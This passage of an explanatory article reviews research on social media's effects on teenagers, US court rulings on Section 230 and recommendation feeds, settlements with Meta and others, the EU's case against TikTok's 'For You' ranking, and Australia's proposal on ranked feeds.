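A verdict about one person cannot settle how social media affects teenagers in general, and researchers disagree about that. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this analysis combined social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls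 and social media alone as high as 0.2, which is still only 4% of the variation.

Neither figure shows cause and effect, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. Studies that follow the same children for years should help, but two large ones conflict. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10 and found that when a child's social media use rose above their own average, depressive symptoms tended to increase the following year, but symptoms did not predict later use. At the University of Manchester, Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression.

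Experiments have mostly recruited adults, often students. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of 0.09 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. Rausch and Haidt replied that trials lasting only a few days mostly measure the discomfort of giving up social media, and that longer trials show a clearer benefit. The 2025 trial in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks supports a small benefit for adults. Its largest estimate was for young women on Instagram, but it had no participants under 18.

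A trial planned in Bradford, England, should be more informative. It would limit pupils aged 12 to 15 to an hour of social media a day, block the apps at night, and have friends cut down together. The last feature matters because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Haidt and Rausch disagree. The evidence is consistent with a small average harm and a larger harm to some girls, but nearly all of it comes from studies that measure hours of use. Two girls who each spend three hours a day on TikTok, one watching videos about football and the other videos about diets, look identical in these data. The studies therefore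 give little guidance on which ranking objective would be safer.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American courts disagree about whether Section 230, a law protecting companies from liability for other people's posts, covers recommendations. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* recounts *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the family of a ten-year-old sued after she died imitating a dangerous "challenge" from her "For You" page. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. In 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

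The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. But it said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of the platform's own.

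Under these rulings, a company that calls its ranking speech strengthens its defence under the First Amendment but weakens its defence under Section 230, because the speech is then its own. The exception in *Moody* also gives companies a reason to rank for more than engagement. A feed that maximizes only engagement may have the weakest claim to protection, while one that also promotes reliable news or demotes insults looks more like a newspaper.

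The open question is now before the courts in California, where a 2024 state law bars platforms from giving minors a personalized feed without a parent's consent. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand and said that each company would have to show how it restricted its own speech. Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that November, alongside suits by Google and TikTok. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suspend the law while the cases continue, which is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that machine learning and generative AI have changed how these platforms operate, including through the spread of recommendation-based feeds.

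A law that required a better objective would probably have more trouble. A ban on using a child's viewing history restricts the data a company may use, whereas an order to promote civil posts would dictate which posts it favours. Bridging-based ranking may therefore be easier for an American company to adopt voluntarily than for a legislature to impose.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, fears that the Los Angeles approach leaves little of Section 230. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, he argues that plaintiffs will always say their complaint is about design if that lets them avoid Section 230. Judges may decide on appeal to what extent plaintiffs can do this.

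### Settlements that leave the objective alone

By June 2026 more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court (Legal Reader, *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*). Few have reached a jury. The next two teenagers due for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. In August Kuhl let another case against Meta proceed, finding that the plaintiffs had expert evidence that its platforms can and do cause the alleged harms (MLex, *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case*, 2026). Snap was to face the second Los Angeles jury but settled with two teenagers during jury selection (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The next trials should begin in March 2027.

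The companies have also had successes. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

State governments have won the largest changes. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety. A judge in that state later imposed $942 million in penalties and limited minors' use to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, Stocktonia reports. In August, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with nearly all the states. A judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

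Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, slightly above the states' figure, and says about 30% of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums. Users under 18 will get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that only a parent can lift, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no like counts. If YouTube and TikTok join, the limit will fall to one hour per app. Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. It has an obvious interest in this claim, but people who left Instagram in the 2020 trial did move to other apps.

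The settlement makes changes to ranking optional. Teenagers can make a feed without personalized recommendations their default, Meta will periodically remind them of this option, and parents can require it. Meta's summary mentions no change to what the ordinary feed maximizes. Optional safeguards have a poor record. According to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, an internal document shown at the trial put use of "Take a Break", Instagram's prompt to close the app, at 1.8% of teenagers. The time limit should affect far more people, because it applies unless a parent acts.

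### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being and to children. They must repeat the assessment every year and submit to independent audits. A company can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody proves that its feed made a particular person ill.

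These platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed without profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A reported 0.2% of users choose this feed. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), 170 million Europeans use TikTok, so at that rate about 340,000 of them would have an unprofiled feed. Companies can make the choice inconvenient. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop its apps from returning users to the profiled feed after they had switched it off.

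A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it relies on everybody's reactions instead of one viewer's. That should stop the feed from learning a teenager's private worries. But ranking by popularity can also favour extreme items, as it did in Germano and colleagues' model of Facebook.

The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings objecting to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says TikTok overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its time-management tools are too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and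 entirely meritless", The Journal reported. In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta, and a second set against TikTok over protections on minors' accounts.

### The November case against "For You"

The findings of 6 November concern the ranking itself. The Commission alleges that when someone lingers on or likes videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the feed treats this as interest and shows more of them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this repetition can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere.

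The Commission's investigators chose to examine videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as people showing what they eat in a day. They argue that one such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can harm a teenager with an eating disorder. Deleting videos would not solve this problem, because moderators who judge videos one at a time would approve all of them.

TikTok already tries to break up such sequences with a technique it calls dispersion, but the Commission found this ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the alleged reason is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' stated wishes.

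This differs from what Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on YouTube, where the sidebar adapted fairly quickly to a change in viewing. TikTok's recommendations may adapt more slowly, or a troubled viewer may keep lingering on videos they have rejected, which the bots in the YouTube study could not do. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. It says it analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used TikTok's internal documents. It has not published an estimate of how many users end up in these sequences or how much worse they feel.

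TikTok may hold better evidence. According to Bloomberg, an internal review found that the company had made changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. One death is not enough to tell what the changes would have prevented, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure, and perhaps distress, in a sample far larger than any academic trial's.

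TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how the platform works, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. TikTok can now inspect the evidence, reply and propose changes, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after formally deciding that it broke the law, and TikTok could challenge that decision in the EU's courts. X received its first fine under the same Act two years after its case opened.

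### Ranking without watch time

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, to make its controls easier to find, and to test the algorithm regularly. It also suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. As an invented example of what this might do, suppose a video's score is the predicted viewing time in seconds, plus 20 times the probability of a like, minus 100 times the probability that the viewer taps "not interested".

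| | Seconds watched | Like | "Not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet video | 30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 21 | −9 |
| Cooking video | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 17 | 2 |

This viewer keeps watching diet videos but seldom likes them and often rejects them. The diet video ranks first when the formula includes viewing time. Removing viewing time puts the cooking video first, which matches the viewer's stated wish.

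Another viewer might like 30% of diet videos and never reject one. For that viewer, the diet video scores 6 even without watch time and still ranks above the cooking video. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely want such videos. Removing watch time from the score would help people who watch against their own wishes. For those who want the videos, TikTok would need to limit repetition regardless of their wishes, which is harder to defend as respect for users' choices.

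The remedy also depends on signals that most people don't give. Without watch time, TikTok would have little information about users who rarely react to videos, unless it also ran surveys. Facebook's experience with negative reactions suggests that even rare signals can help, but nobody has published an experiment that removes watch time from a feed like TikTok's and measures how its users feel.

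The Commission also proposed a KIDS Act in September, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A company could meet that rule by adding survey responses with a tiny weight, leaving its ranking almost unchanged. Regulators would therefore have to check the weights as well as the list of signals.

### Australia's proposal

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, and in 2026 it also proposed rules on ranked feeds. The experiments suggest that the effect of any such rule depends mostly on whether ranking is on or off by default. If people have to switch it off themselves, hardly any are likely to, judging by the 0.2% figure from Europe.

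If the unranked feed became the default, people would probably use the platforms less, as they did in the 2020 experiments. A rule covering every platform would give them less reason to move to another app. Facebook users would see less abuse but perhaps more posts from untrustworthy sources, unless the company kept a separate quality filter. Existing users' political attitudes and well-being would probably change little in the first few months, since switching off the ranked feed for X's regular users had no detectable effect on either.

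An unranked feed may affect new users differently. Ranking on X influenced which accounts people followed, but an Australian who joins at 16 with an unranked feed would choose accounts without that influence. The benefit might therefore appear slowly, as new users replace old ones, and a review after one year could miss it.

A national default would also affect politicians and publishers, which experiments on scattered users do not. Researchers could compare what Australian parties post before and after the change with what parties post in New Zealand, where the old ranking would remain. They would need to start collecting posts before the rule took effect.
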